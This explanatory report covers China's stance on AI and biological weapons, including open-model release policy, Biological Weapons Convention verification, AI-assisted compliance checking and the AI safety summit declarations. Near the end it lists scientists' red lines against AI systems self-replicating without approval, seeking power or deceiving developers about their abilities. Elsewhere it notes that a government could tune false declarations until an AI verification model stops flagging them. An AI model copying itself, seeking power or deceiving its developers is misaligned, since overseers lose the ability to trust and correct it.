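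Of these benefits, inspection is the most relevant to biology, and the Shanghai results are an example. Anyone with enough computing power could repeat the tests on DeepSeek-R1 and get roughly the same answers. Claude's scores are harder to check because Anthropic can change or retire the model. But finding a flaw doesn't fix the copies people have already downloaded, so inspection is most useful before release.

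The American case against Chinese open models mixes two arguments, one of which is about biological weapons and would apply to an open model from any country. Goldsmith, an Australian specialist writing for an American audience, makes this argument in *Establishing US-China cooperation on open-source AI-biosecurity risks*. He argues that terrorists could build on open models beyond anyone's oversight and that the danger is not specific to any one state. He also says that many foreign developers have not matched the commitments of OpenAI and Anthropic, but he gives no test results to show how much difference this makes.

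The other argument is about dependence on China, including worries about censorship, security holes and the loss of markets to Chinese companies. These may be good reasons for an American agency to avoid DeepSeek, but they have no bearing on whether the model would help someone make a weapon. Washington doesn't oppose open weights as such, although a dangerous American model would be just as impossible to recall as a Chinese one. The Trump administration's AI plan of July 2025 encouraged American companies to publish open models, partly so that other countries would not rely on Chinese ones.

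Much of the disagreement is about what to compare a new model with. Supporters of open release compare it with what people can already download, and it often adds very little. Opponents reply that each release raises the baseline for the next one. Tse and colleagues accept both points. They want developers to measure the added risk of each release, but warn that small increases can add up to a large one even if each looked acceptable.

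They propose adapting the coloured zones. In the green zone, a developer can publish a model in full, as long as the altered versions people are likely to make would also be acceptable. In the yellow zone, the developer should hold back the parameters at first and offer access through its own service or to vetted researchers. In the red zone, it should suspend the release. Z.AI did something like this with its GLM-5.3 model in August 2026. Vetted security partners tested it first, wider access followed, and the company published the parameters only after finishing its safety evaluations.

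That is more careful than publishing everything on the first day, though the company decided for itself when the model was safe enough. Its choice of security partners suggests it was thinking about hacking at least as much as biology. Tse and colleagues look to the training data for a safeguard that survives release, as TC260 did in 2024. They call filtering out hazardous material one of the most durable defences available.

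If testers discover after release that a model belongs in the red zone, its developer can do almost nothing about it. The remaining option is to make the rest of society harder to attack, for example by requiring companies that make DNA to screen their orders.

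## What does China argue in the Biological Weapons Convention?

China argues that the Biological Weapons Convention (BWC) needs a legally binding protocol to verify that members comply. It also argues that controls on dangerous biology should not keep developing countries from using biotechnology peacefully. It has said almost nothing about AI in the treaty's meetings. The United States, which ended the last talks on a protocol in 2001, proposed an AI-based verification system in September 2025 but gave few details.

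### What the treaty bans

Article I of the BWC forbids members to develop, produce, stockpile or otherwise acquire biological agents or toxins "of types and in quantities that have no justification" for peaceful purposes. The ban depends on purpose, and the article lists no forbidden organisms. A laboratory may keep anthrax bacteria to test a vaccine but not to fill a bomb, and armies may do research to protect their soldiers. The treaty also bans weapons and equipment designed to deliver such agents. It doesn't expressly ban their use, which the Geneva Protocol of 1925 had already prohibited, but members have since agreed that any use would violate the BWC.

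The convention's ban covers agents "whatever their origin or method of production", so it applies to a virus designed with AI. The ban is harder to apply to an AI model, which is neither an agent nor a delivery device and may also help vaccine researchers. The convention applies to models mostly through two other articles, which forbid members to help any state make biological weapons and require each government to enforce the ban at home.

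### Why nobody checks

When governments negotiated the treaty in the early 1970s, the Soviet Union would not accept inspectors on its territory. The United States had given up biological weapons in 1969 and preferred a ban without inspections to no ban. The Soviet Union signed and then secretly ran the largest biological weapons programme in history.

A member that suspects another of cheating can ask for consultations or complain to the UN Security Council, where any of the five permanent members, including China and the United States, can veto an investigation. The treaty's support office has only a few staff and no inspectors.

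From 1995 to 2001, members negotiated a protocol for checking compliance with the convention. Under the draft, states would have declared their most relevant laboratories and factories, a new organisation would have visited some of them, and members could have requested an investigation of a suspected violation. The United States rejected the draft in July 2001, saying it would not catch a determined cheat and could expose American biodefence work and companies' trade secrets. The talks stopped because they required consensus.

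The American objections had some substance, since a factory that makes vaccines can also grow a weapon, and staff can clean equipment before a visit. Supporters answered that inspections could make cheating slower, more expensive and riskier even if they could not prove a country innocent. China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs says in *The Biological Weapons Convention* (2026) that China "regretted" the failure. But China was also among the governments that had wanted changes to the draft, and after the American rejection none of them had to decide whether to accept it.

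### China's case for inspections

In 2022, the BWC's Ninth Review Conference set up a working group to strengthen the treaty, possibly with legally binding measures. According to The Herald's *China to further advance global biosecurity governance*, China welcomed the decision and said it had proposed a verification mechanism at the conference.

In a later paper to the working group, China called a verification mechanism "the most effective way to ensure compliance and build mutual trust", according to its Ministry of Foreign Affairs. China asked the group to discuss the details of such a mechanism to prepare for new treaty negotiations.

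The Chinese government repeated the demand in a November 2025 white paper from its State Council Information Office, *China's Arms Control, Disarmament, and Nonproliferation in the New Era*. The white paper also supports "a dedicated global biological arms control and biosecurity agency". The obvious model is the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW), which inspects chemical plants around the world.

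China risks little by calling for inspections while the United States refuses them. The best evidence that China would accept them is its record with chemical weapons inspections. By the end of 2024, the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons had carried out 701 inspections in China, 508 of them at civilian industrial sites, according to China's State Council Information Office. China says it has received more of these inspections than any other country.

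Biological inspections would be harder for states to accept than chemical ones, and less conclusive. Chemical inspectors can compare the tonnes a factory declares with the tonnes it holds, but a small sample of a living organism can grow into a large stock, so measuring what a laboratory holds would reveal little. Inspectors would have to ask what people were working on and why, including at military medical institutes. The white paper doesn't specify which sites inspectors could enter, how much notice they would give or who could send them, so it leaves unclear how intrusive a system China wants.

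China takes part in a UN mechanism for investigating the alleged use of biological and chemical weapons. It has nominated experts and laboratories, and hosted laboratory exercises. The mechanism covers only alleged use, so it can't detect a secret programme whose weapons have never been used.

### Peaceful use and export controls

Under Article X of the BWC, members promise each other the fullest possible exchange of biological equipment, materials and knowledge for peaceful purposes. The preprint *BWC Article X* (2025) explains that each state decides for itself how much it must share, because there is no protocol or institution to interpret the promise.

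At the 2016 review conference, China and Pakistan proposed the code of conduct that became the Tianjin Guidelines, along with an international mechanism for both export controls and cooperation. Exporting countries coordinate their controls in the Australia Group, an informal club of mostly rich countries that China has not joined.

If a public laboratory in Pakistan orders a machine for growing bacteria, the supplier's government may refuse a licence because the machine could also be used in a weapons programme. The laboratory cannot appeal to any international body. Importing states want a way to challenge such refusals, while exporting states insist on making these decisions themselves. A review body might expose some refusals that were meant to protect an industry. But it would also have to ask for the exporter's reasons, which may rest on intelligence that no government would share with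 a committee that includes the buyer's government.

China uses export controls itself. It issued rules on biological exports in 2002, expanded the control list in 2006, and brought new regulations on dual-use goods into force in December 2024. But it objects to other countries' motives for using them. In the white paper, China opposes using export controls as "a tool for decoupling" and says a few countries restrict technology "in the name of nonproliferation". In 2021 it took the same complaint to the UN General Assembly in a resolution on peaceful uses. The white paper says the Assembly later adopted the resolution again "by an overwhelming majority", though the United States and most of its allies voted against it.

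As with AI chips, China offers no test for telling whether an export control is meant for security or for commercial advantage. A shared test would be especially useful for biological AI models.

### What China has said about AI

China is not known to have submitted a BWC working paper on AI. The Foreign Ministry's account of China's record under the treaty, updated in April 2026, covers its working papers, workshops and joint statements in some detail but does not mention AI.

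The white paper of November 2025, which links AI to chemical weapons but not to biological ones, comes close to the subject in three places:

- The biological section warns of "greater risks of misuse and abuse" of new biotechnologies.
- The section on military AI calls for human control of weapon systems and for measures against proliferation, without specifying what might proliferate.
- The chapter on non-proliferation says scientific progress has made the risk of non-state groups acquiring weapons of mass destruction more complicated.

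The government did not combine these passages into a policy on AI and biological weapons. China's disarmament ambassador, Shen Jian, had made the same distinction between biology and chemistry a month earlier in a speech to a UN General Assembly committee, *Statement by H.E. Ambassador SHEN Jian At the Thematic Debate* (Shen, 2025). He warned that people could misuse biotechnology and recommended the Tianjin Guidelines, but he raised AI only when discussing chemical weapons, where China supported "actively addressing the challenges" that AI posed.

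Part of the reason may be that the BWC has no organization comparable to the OPCW, with which China held its workshop on AI and chemical safety.

### Trump's proposal for AI verification

On 23 September 2025 President Donald Trump told the UN General Assembly that his administration would lead an international effort to enforce the BWC "by pioneering an AI verification system that everyone can trust". He introduced the idea by blaming "reckless experiments overseas" for the COVID-19 pandemic, referring to the theory that the virus escaped from a Chinese laboratory.

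The passage took less than two minutes of a 58-minute speech. The White House published no plan to go with it, according to *A very thin gruel, indeed* (2026), an article on the disarmament blog The Trench by a writer who has attended BWC meetings for 29 years. Russia nonetheless called the proposal "brilliant", and the Carnegie Endowment considered it a meaningful change of tone from the United States, which had answered decades of calls for verification with "tepid and ambiguous statements".

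Shen's speech in October is the closest known Chinese reply to the American idea of AI verification. He did not mention Trump or AI verification, but he repeated China's case for a verification mechanism and said that China "welcomes concrete proposals from all sides in this regard". This does not rule out the American idea, though "concrete" may have been a polite way of saying that the idea lacked detail.

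The United States had a chance to supply the details in Geneva that December, but it submitted no working paper. Thomas DiNanno, the State Department's under secretary for arms control, did speak at a lunchtime event on 15 December. The event's flyer, UNODA's *Modern Tools for Modern Threats* (2025), listed "What exactly is AI?" as its first question.

DiNanno suggested that AI could help states fill in their yearly declarations, flag worrying research, monitor supply chains, detect outbreaks early, trace their source and screen DNA orders. He did not turn to verification until his last paragraph, where he called for "new thinking" without connecting it to AI. The Trench reports that the speakers avoided a campaigner's questions about how anyone would test such a system or maintain trust in it.

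Most of DiNanno's suggestions are sensible, and countries could adopt several of them without a treaty. They would help governments carry out the BWC at home, which is different from checking whether another government is breaking it.

### What AI could check, and what it could not

AI could help with verification because much of the evidence is text and data, in many languages, and too plentiful for a small staff to read. The Georgetown Security Studies Review makes this case for using it in a treaty without an inspectorate. A system might work like this:

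1. It collects public records and whatever members agree to submit, and translates them.
2. It works out which records refer to the same laboratory, company or scientist.
3. It compares the records and looks for contradictions, such as a laboratory that publishes research on a pathogen missing from its country's declaration.
4. It ranks the contradictions by how serious they look.
5. Human experts throw out the obvious mistakes and ask the state concerned to explain the rest.
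6. If the explanation is poor, members decide whether to ask for a visit or make a formal complaint.

The BWC has no agreed procedure for the last two steps beyond consultations and the Security Council. AI could therefore raise more suspicions than states can settle under the treaty.

The table shows what each type of evidence could contribute.

| Evidence | What AI could do | What would stay unknown |
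|---|---|---|
| Yearly declarations | Find gaps, and changes from earlier years | Whether a state has left out a secret site |
| Scientific papers and patents | Find teams working on sensitive subjects, or teams that suddenly stop publishing | Whether a team went quiet for secrecy or for lack of money |
| Trade data | Compare a laboratory's purchases with its declared work | What the buyer does with equipment that has many uses |
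| DNA orders | Spot a customer who splits an order among several suppliers | Why the customer wants the DNA |
| Disease reports | Notice an unusual outbreak early | Often, whether it was natural, accidental or deliberate |

False alarms would be a serious problem because real violations are presumably rare. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the world has 10,000 relevant laboratories and five are breaking the treaty. A system that caught four of the five and wrongly flagged only 1% of the others would list about 104 laboratories, about 100 of them innocent. Experts could work through a list of that length, but a government that wanted to embarrass a rival could also publish a name from it.

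Under Article I, whether work is banned often depends on its intent, which is the hardest thing to establish. Two laboratories could buy the same equipment, order the same DNA and run the same experiments, one to develop a vaccine and the other a weapon. The outside world learned the scale of the Soviet programme largely from scientists who defected and could explain what the work was for. AI could help investigators check a defector's account against old records, but someone would still have to decide whether to believe it. *How AI Can Help Enforce the Biological Weapons Convention* (Annett, Giordano and Melley, 2026) likewise concludes that AI can assist analysts but can't replace human judgement about compliance.

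Trump promised a system "that everyone can trust", but China would be unlikely to accept a finding against it from a secret American model, and the United States would be just as unlikely to accept one from a secret Chinese model. If both countries could inspect the model, each could check that the other had not rigged it. But a government with something to hide could then also test its false declarations on the model and revise them until they no longer caused an alarm, whereas it would be harder to prepare for on-site inspectors.

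### What the two countries accuse each other of

The US State Department says in its yearly compliance reports that China once had an offensive biological weapons programme and has never acknowledged it. It says the United States doesn't have enough information to tell whether China dismantled the programme, as the treaty requires. The concern about toxin research at Chinese military medical institutes comes from the same reports.

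These reports give conclusions but very little of the evidence. They also claim less than some headlines suggest, because they express uncertainty about whether China ended an old programme and do not find that it has one now. China denies breaking the treaty, saying it has "always implemented all its obligations" and submitted a declaration every year since 1989. Those declarations are China's own account, so they can't settle whether it has complied.

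China's main accusations date from 2022. In April that year Li Song, then its disarmament ambassador, said that the United States carried out more military biological activity than any other country and was the only one to oppose a verification mechanism. He also cited Russian documents about American-funded laboratories in Ukraine and asked the United States for an explanation, according to the Romanian report *Li Song, ambasadorul Chinei pentru dezarmare*, published by Curierul Național.

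The charge about verification has the best support, given what happened in 2001, but it was out of date by the end of 2022, when the United States joined the consensus for a working group to discuss verification. The charge about military activity is true in that the United States spends heavily on biodefence, but the treaty permits biodefence, so the size of the spending is not evidence of a weapons programme.

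The United States answered that it had openly supported 46 Ukrainian laboratories, clinics and diagnostic sites to help them detect disease and store pathogens safely. The UN's disarmament chief told the Security Council in March 2022 that she knew of no biological weapons programme in Ukraine. Russia called a special meeting of BWC members that September, which reached no agreement, and then asked the Security Council to set up an investigation. Only China voted with Russia that November. The United States, Britain and France voted against, and the other ten members abstained. The documents Russia presented showed that the laboratories existed and that Americans had paid for some of their work, neither of which was secret.

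The quarrel over COVID-19 is mostly outside the BWC. In April 2025 the White House published a web page that blamed a laboratory leak in Wuhan, and ten days later Beijing published a white paper suggesting that the virus might have appeared in the United States first. No published evidence has settled where the virus came from. Even if it escaped from a laboratory, an accident during peaceful research would not violate a treaty against weapons. Trump blurred this distinction in his speech, which gave China a reason to suspect that the United States would aim an AI verification system at Wuhan.

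AI would do little to resolve any of these disputes. Any surviving records of a Chinese programme from the 1980s are on paper in closed archives, and the argument about Ukraine was over the purpose of laboratories already known to exist.

### The working group's last year

The working group was due to finish in December 2025 but could not agree on its report. Although Russia had praised the American idea three months earlier, it then blocked the agenda of the annual meeting of BWC members, and the meeting ended within a day. Members gave the group three more one-week sessions in 2026.

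The draft report would create two permanent mechanisms, one to advise members on science and one to organise help for developing countries. It would also set up a group to work on compliance and verification. Adopting the report would therefore start a new round of talks on inspections, and any inspections would come much later.

The second of the three sessions ran from 17 to 21 August 2026. The chair, the Brazilian ambassador Frederico Meyer, opened it by citing recent reports of AI-designed viruses. He said that the convergence of AI and biology "is creating new security challenges", as well as opportunities for medicine. CBW Events' *The Ninth Session of the BWC Working Group* (2026), a set of daily reports by the observer Richard Guthrie, records no Chinese response to his remarks on AI.

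China and the United States clashed on the first day over the Tianjin Guidelines. The United States proposed deleting the sentence that mentioned them, although the State Department had supported their drafting in 2021. China replied that earlier drafts had said members would "endorse" the Guidelines and that it would accept nothing weaker than "acknowledge". Iran suggested "take note". None of the three verbs would oblige a laboratory to do anything, so the argument was mostly about credit. China had been building support for the Guidelines, including through a joint statement with Brazil and Pakistan a year earlier, which UNODA (2025) lists among the meeting's documents.

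More importantly, the United States also questioned the words "legally-binding" in the passage on verification. Legally binding verification is China's central demand, and the objection suggests that Trump's promise to enforce the treaty has not persuaded the United States to support a protocol. Even so, by the end of the week delegates had agreed on most of the list of subjects that verification talks might cover.

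By the end of August, members had accepted about 93.5% of the text, at least informally. But approval of each paragraph is provisional until members accept the entire report, which any one of them can block. The unsettled parts include sanctions and refused exports, which members have argued over for decades. CBW Events names Iran and Russia, rather than China or the United States, as the two delegations that had objected to the general direction of the talks in recent sessions.

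If the science mechanism survives, it would be the natural place for the BWC to deal with AI. A review group would report to members every year and could set up temporary working groups on particular subjects. A working group on biological AI models could examine test results from several countries, including China, even if members had not resolved the dispute about inspections.

The last session is scheduled for 7–11 December 2026. The annual meeting of members follows on 14–16 December and is due to set the dates of the Tenth Review Conference in 2027. Meyer wants that conference to put the decisions into effect immediately, because the one after it is not until 2032. Leonardo Bencini, the Italian ambassador who presided over the 2022 conference, warned in August that "the whole process risks imploding" without agreement.

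Some delegates have privately begun to wonder whether the 1925 Geneva Protocol would be a better basis for work on biological weapons. China would lose a good deal from that change, because the Protocol offers no basis for inspecting laboratories, since it bans only the use of such weapons, and has no equivalent of the Convention's Article X on peaceful cooperation.

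## What has China signed at international meetings on AI safety?

China has endorsed four of the seven main AI declarations that governments have issued at summits since 2023. Of those four, only the Bletchley Declaration is known to mention a biological risk, and it refers to biotechnology rather than weapons. China did not sign the summit text that explicitly warns that AI could help people make biological weapons. It has supported the United Nations' new AI bodies more consistently. The most explicit warnings about biology with Chinese signatories come from scientists who signed as individuals.

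### Seven declarations

The seven declarations come from two series of summits, and none is legally binding. One series covers AI in general and began at Bletchley Park, England, in November 2023. The Netherlands and South Korea started the other, on Responsible AI in the Military Domain (REAIM), in The Hague in February 2023. Both series held a summit in Seoul in 2024, so "China refused to sign in Seoul" could refer to either of two texts.

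| Summit | Did China attend? | Did China sign? | Did the US sign? | Does the text name biological risk? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The Hague, military AI, February 2023 | Yes | Yes | Yes | None reported |
| Bletchley Park, November 2023 | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes, "biotechnology" |
| Seoul, AI in general, May 2024 | Reportedly, the ministers' session only | No | Yes | Yes, "chemical or biological weapons" |
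| Seoul, military AI, September 2024 | Yes | No | Yes | Only as part of "weapons of mass destruction" |
| Paris, February 2025 | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| A Coruña, military AI, February 2026 | Yes | No | No | None reported |
| New Delhi, February 2026 | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |

In *The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* (UK government, 2023), China, 27 other countries and the European Union said they were "especially concerned" about the risks of advanced AI in fields such as cybersecurity and biotechnology. They saw potential for "serious, even catastrophic, harm", deliberate or accidental. Their commitments were loose, as each country would build its own policies, which might differ according to "national circumstances".

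That wording suited China, whose vice minister of science and technology, Wu Zhaohui, told the Bletchley summit that all countries had equal rights to develop and use AI. China had made the same claim two weeks earlier in its Global AI Governance Initiative.

Ministers from 27 countries and a representative of the EU were more specific at the AI Seoul Summit the following May. Their *Seoul Ministerial Statement for Advancing AI Safety, Innovation and Inclusivity* (2024) came closer than the other six texts to a shared test for biological risk. They recognised that a model could pose a severe risk if it could "meaningfully assist non-state actors" in developing, producing, acquiring or using chemical or biological weapons. They also planned to identify the thresholds at which a model's risks would be severe without safeguards, and hoped to have proposals ready for the next summit in Paris.

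In Seoul, one Chinese company, Zhipu AI (now called Z.AI), joined 15 other developers in a voluntary pledge to publish their plans for handling severe risks. The pledge does not commit the Chinese government.

In Paris, the hosts gave more attention to access, jobs and energy. The final statement praised the work on safety at Bletchley and Seoul but set no thresholds and did not mention biological danger. China and 57 other countries backed it, as did the EU and the African Union, according to China Daily (2025).

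The New Delhi declaration of February 2026 went further in the same direction. Its passage on security relies on "industry-led voluntary measures" and a shared library of tools and benchmarks, and doesn't mention weapons, misuse or loss of control (AI Impact Summit, 2026). Fortune's *India's AI Impact Summit closes with the New Delhi Declaration* (2026) reported that 88 countries and international organisations supported it, and the published list now has 89.

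The general summits attracted far more signatures as their texts became less specific about danger. China was not solely responsible for that change, since France and India hosted the later meetings and the United States also endorsed the New Delhi text. Still, China's signature in 2026 is weaker evidence of concern about biological misuse than its signature in 2023.

### Why China did not sign in Seoul

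China has given no known public reason for not signing the ministers' statement of May 2024. The most obvious difference from the Bletchley Declaration is the sentence on biological weapons, but China seems unlikely to have objected to the subject itself. Four months later, the Chinese standards committee TC260 published a very similar warning in its Safety Governance Framework. The ministers also tied their sentence to the Biological Weapons Convention, which China says it wants to strengthen.

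Other parts of the statement look more awkward for Beijing. The ministers planned to share test data and develop testing guidelines through their AI safety institutes, but China had no such institute at the time. China also had little part in the summit's main event, an online meeting of leaders the day before. The UK government's *Seoul Statement of Intent toward International Cooperation on AI Safety Science* (2024) shows that those leaders represented ten countries and the EU, all of them American allies or close partners. China objects to small groups writing rules for everyone, so it would have had reason to hold back the next day. These explanations are inferences from the texts and the guest list.

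China did not endorse the Blueprint for Action at the September 2024 summit on military AI, though it sent a delegation led by Ma Shengkun, a deputy head of the Foreign Ministry's arms control department. Sixty-one states supported the blueprint, according to the South Korean Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *Outcome of Responsible AI in Military Domain (REAIM) Summit 2024* (2024).

The next day, a Chinese reporter asked about the summit. In the Chinese Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *Foreign Ministry Spokesperson Mao Ning's Regular Press Conference on September 11, 2024* (2024), Mao said the delegation had explained China's principles, including "a prudent and responsible attitude" and support for multilateralism, and that other parties had received these principles well. She didn't say why China had not signed. The Party-run tabloid Global Times (2024) complained that foreign media had "hyped"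 the matter.

Many outsiders linked China's refusal to sign the Blueprint to nuclear weapons. The headlines of AFP's story in Fortune, *China refuses to sign agreement to ban AI from controlling nuclear weapons* (2024), and GZERO Media's *China's nuclear noncommitment* (2024) both made this link. Both make the Blueprint sound narrower than it was, and AFP's also describes it as a ban, though it bans nothing. The full text, reproduced in The Readable's *Full statement* (2024), has 20 points. Half of one point says that it is "especially crucial" to keep humans in control of decisions to use nuclear weapons.

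The nuclear explanation is still plausible. The clause closely follows the wording of American nuclear policy from 2022, which China may not have wanted to adopt as a general standard. But the principle alone can't have been the obstacle, because Xi Jinping accepted human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons in a meeting with President Joe Biden two months later. China may have preferred to make that concession directly to the United States, from which it could expect something in return.

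In the other half of that point, which is the half that matters for biology, the states stressed the need to prevent AI from contributing to the spread of weapons of mass destruction, including to terrorists. They also called for controls to stop "irresponsible actors" from acquiring harmful military AI, as long as these did not undermine "equitable access" to civilian AI. China has asked for much the same balance in its own papers since 2021, so objecting only to this part would have meant rejecting its own position.

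China's stated preference for the UN may also help explain why it did not sign the 2024 Blueprint. When China endorsed the "call to action" in The Hague in 2023, it recommended working through the UN, according to *US, China, other nations urge 'responsible' use of military artificial intelligence*, a Reuters report in the South China Morning Post. That text was modest enough for China to sign anyway. The 2024 Blueprint set out principles for future governance and acknowledged a separate American-led declaration on military AI that China had not joined, so signing the Blueprint would have given more weight to a process outside the UN.

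But China's preference for the UN is only part of the explanation, because China also withheld support from a resolution the General Assembly passed in 2025 on the risks of combining AI with nuclear weapons. Every nuclear-armed state voted against it or abstained, as *The Uncertain Future of the REAIM Summit* (2026) notes. The paper, from the Singaporean school of international studies RSIS, attributes this resistance to the nuclear powers' reluctance to accept conditions on their arsenals.

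### A Coruña, where neither power signed

The military series met again in A Coruña, Spain, on 4 and 5 February 2026. Of the 85 states that attended, 40 had endorsed the outcome when RSIS wrote about it later that month. The Spanish Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *A Coruña Declaration* (2026) now lists 45 endorsing states, and neither China nor the United States is among them.

Delegates told Reuters that tension between the United States and its European allies had made some countries hesitate (Waldersee, 2026, *US, China opt out of joint declaration on AI use in military*). That tension may explain the decisions of the United States and a few nervous allies, but it explains China's less well, because China had already declined to sign the Blueprint in 2024, when the United States and its allies were united behind it. China may have kept to its earlier position while the United States changed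 its own.

According to RSIS, the Netherlands and South Korea sponsored the General Assembly's resolutions on military AI to bring ideas from the military summits to more states. RSIS therefore considers it misleading to say, as some observers do, that the summits lost support because the Assembly had started to discuss the subject. One of the resolutions called for three days of informal talks in Geneva in June 2026. Such talks have an advantage for China because every UN member can take part from the start.

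### The UN's panel and dialogue

In August 2025, the UN General Assembly set up two bodies for discussing AI governance (*General Assembly Takes Action on Drafts on Security Council Equitable Representation*, United Nations). Neither can make rules. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI reviews existing research each year, much as the UN's climate panel does for climate science, and the Global Dialogue on AI Governance gives governments a place to discuss the results.

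China supported both bodies but did not lead their creation. The idea for them came from the 2024 Global Digital Compact. In remarks published by UN India, UN Secretary-General António Guterres said the compact had "the full support of China". Spain and Costa Rica then chaired the negotiations on the details. China's own UN project was the 2024 resolution on AI capacity building.

The UN chose the panel's 40 members from more than 2,600 candidates. They serve in a personal capacity until February 2029, according to Digital Watch's *UN General Assembly appoints experts to the Independent International Scientific Panel*. The General Assembly appointed them on 12 February 2026 by 117 votes to 2, with the United States and Paraguay against. China and Russia voted in favour, as did America's allies in Europe and Asia, the Inquirer reported.

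Two of the panel's members are Chinese. Song Haitao heads an AI research institute in Shanghai, and Wang Jian founded the cloud computing arm of the technology company Alibaba. Wang also directs Zhejiang Lab, which helped build the Genos DNA models. He would be well placed to explain biological AI models to the panel, but he would also be judging a technology that his own laboratory releases.

Yoshua Bengio, a Canadian computer scientist, and Maria Ressa, a Filipino journalist, chair the panel, which published a preliminary report in July 2026. It gave the United States' share of the capacity of the 500 largest AI supercomputers as about 75% and China's as 15%, according to Tanner, Kerry and colleagues (2026), in *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide*. The report covered biosecurity among other risks. The chairs made no policy recommendations because they thought doing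 so would politicise the evidence. A government can therefore praise the report without accepting any particular limit on its laboratories.

The dialogue held its first session in Geneva on 6 and 7 July 2026. China's ambassador there, Jia Guide, called for the UN to be the main channel for governing AI and for a focus on capacity building. He also defined digital sovereignty as a country's right to choose AI products "without being coerced into taking sides", according to the Chinese Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *Ambassador Jia Guide Delivers Remarks on "Bridging AI Divides"* (2026). This was presumably aimed at American pressure on other countries to avoid Chinese technology.

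The ministry's summary of Jia's speech includes nothing on misuse or weapons, but this is weak evidence of China's priorities because safety was a separate theme of the session. The written consultations beforehand are better evidence. Tanner and colleagues report that the consultations drew over 1,500 submissions, and that governments were the only group to rank capacity building first, while most other groups put safety first. China's emphasis on access is therefore fairly typical of governments at the UN, where developing countries have most of the votes.

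At a UN summit on the uses of AI in Geneva that week, CAICT, an institute under China's industry ministry, launched a more practical initiative to pool methods and benchmarks for evaluating models. Foreign partners could use it to propose shared tests of models' biological knowledge, which most Chinese safety tests leave out.

Chinese diplomats spoke about AI again at the UN in the following months. In August, Sun Xiaobo, the Foreign Ministry's coordinator for AI affairs, told a UN meeting that China was speeding up research into broader AI legislation, according to the Reuters report in The Straits Times. In September, Sun Lei, China's deputy permanent representative to the UN, urged governments to be cautious with military AI to avoid miscalculation and an arms race. Neither reported remark was about biology.

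The dialogue's second session is due in New York in May 2027. Participants in a discussion summarised by Tanner and colleagues noted that the General Assembly has authorised no later sessions, although the panel's term runs until 2029. If members don't extend the dialogue, China will lose the UN forum on AI that best fits its demand for equal representation.

### The American position

The United States has moved in almost the opposite direction from China. Under President Biden it signed every text in the table up to 2024, including both from Seoul. It also led the UN General Assembly's first resolution on safe AI in March 2024, which China co-sponsored. Under President Donald Trump it declined to sign the Paris statement, and Vice President JD Vance warned at the meeting that too much regulation could kill the industry. Britain did not sign either. Its government said the statement lacked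 practical clarity on global governance and did not do enough to address national security.

The United States has since opposed the UN's role directly. It criticised the idea of international AI governance at the Security Council in September 2025, a day before the dialogue launched, according to CSIS's *What the UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Reveals*. Five months later, it insisted on a recorded vote on the panel, which it considered an overreach of the UN's mandate.

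Michael Kratsios, who led the American delegation in New Delhi, said on 20 February 2026 that "we totally reject global governance of AI" (AFP, *US 'totally' rejects global AI governance*, SpaceDaily, 2026). The United States still endorsed the New Delhi declaration, which was published the next day. The two positions are compatible because the declaration gives no international body any authority and treats most of its projects as voluntary.

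The United States still attends UN meetings on AI, but sends less senior officials. In Geneva it was represented by Katie Strickland, an adviser in the White House science office, who spoke about AI adoption and economic growth. Both governments therefore used the session mainly to promote the spread of AI. But China wants the UN to have the central role in decisions about AI, while the United States prefers to work with companies and chosen partners.

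This gives China a diplomatic advantage that has little to do with safety. It can vote with 116 other countries for a scientific panel that puts almost no burden on its own developers, and leave the United States nearly isolated. A UN proposal that required something of Chinese laboratories, such as publishing the results of biological tests, would better test China's commitment, but neither UN body has the power to require that.

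### The International AI Safety Report

The International AI Safety Report, a scientific review that grew out of the Bletchley summit, is older than the UN panel and separate from it. Bengio chairs both. Governments and international organisations nominate an advisory panel that comments on drafts of the report, but Bengio and the writers decide what goes in, so nominating an adviser doesn't amount to approving the findings.

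Chinese experts have taken part since the interim edition of May 2024. Zeng Yi of the Chinese Academy of Sciences represented China on its advisory panel, and Andrew Yao and Zhang Yaqin, both of Tsinghua University, served as senior advisers. The ministers in Seoul welcomed the interim edition, but China did not sign their statement. *TIME* reported that China and other countries backed the 2026 edition, while the United States declined to.

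That edition came out in February 2026, shortly before the New Delhi summit. It found that general-purpose AI can provide information useful for making biological and chemical weapons, including details about pathogens and expert-level laboratory instructions. Several developers had added safeguards to models they released in 2025 because they could not rule out that the models would help novices do this. It remained unclear how much the need for materials, equipment and practical skill limited people trying to make such weapons.

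The edition also discussed specialised biological tools, citing a survey in which about 23% of the most capable tools had a high potential for misuse. Most of those were fully open source. These findings describe a serious possibility, but there is a lack of good evidence about how likely it is. They are consistent with the laboratory trial in which novices with AI did about as well as novices with the internet alone. They are far more specific than anything in the New Delhi declaration, which governments adopted less than three weeks later.

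### What scientists have signed

Scientists from China and the West have gone further in statements of their own, which bind no government. The best known come from the International Dialogues on AI Safety, a series of meetings that began in Britain in October 2023. At the second meeting, in Beijing in March 2024, the participants agreed on five red lines that no AI system should cross. They were:

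- copying or improving itself without human approval;
- seeking power;
- helping people develop weapons;
- carrying out serious cyberattacks on its own;
- deceiving its developers about its abilities or its tendency to cross the other lines.

The scientists' red line on weapons is that no AI system should substantially increase anyone's ability to design weapons of mass destruction or to violate the biological or chemical weapons conventions. The Beijing statement does not specify how to measure that increase or how large it must be to count as "substantial", and applying the red line would require agreement on both.

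The participants, who included Yao, Zhang Yaqin and Zeng, also wanted governments to register models above certain levels of computing power or ability. China bases registration on influence over public opinion, so it would have to change its criteria to adopt the scientists' proposal, and it has not done so.

The American non-profit NTI published a statement that deals only with AI and the life sciences and has 43 signatories. Four work at Chinese organisations: Yao, Zeng, Weiwen Zhang of the Tianjin biosecurity centre and Brian Tse of Concordia AI. The signatories warn that AI could make it easier for malicious people to design, build and use a dangerous biological agent, and that it could extend what a skilled team can do, for example by helping it design a pathogen that spreads more easily than any found in nature. They think such misuse could become feasible "within the next few years"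 without sufficient guardrails.

The signatories also worry that an AI-designed biological agent might evade the systems that detect outbreaks, resist existing treatments or get past the checks that DNA suppliers run on orders. AI agents that plan experiments and operate laboratory robots could also cause an accident. The signatories ask governments, companies and scientists to develop safeguards together, but the statement doesn't specify which ones.

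No Chinese official has signed a declaration this detailed at any of the seven summits. The signatures show that respected Chinese scientists share the concern, but they don't show how widely it is shared, because the same few people keep appearing. Yao and Zeng, for example, supported both statements and advised on the International AI Safety Report. Weiwen Zhang's signature is different because he can judge the biological claims himself.

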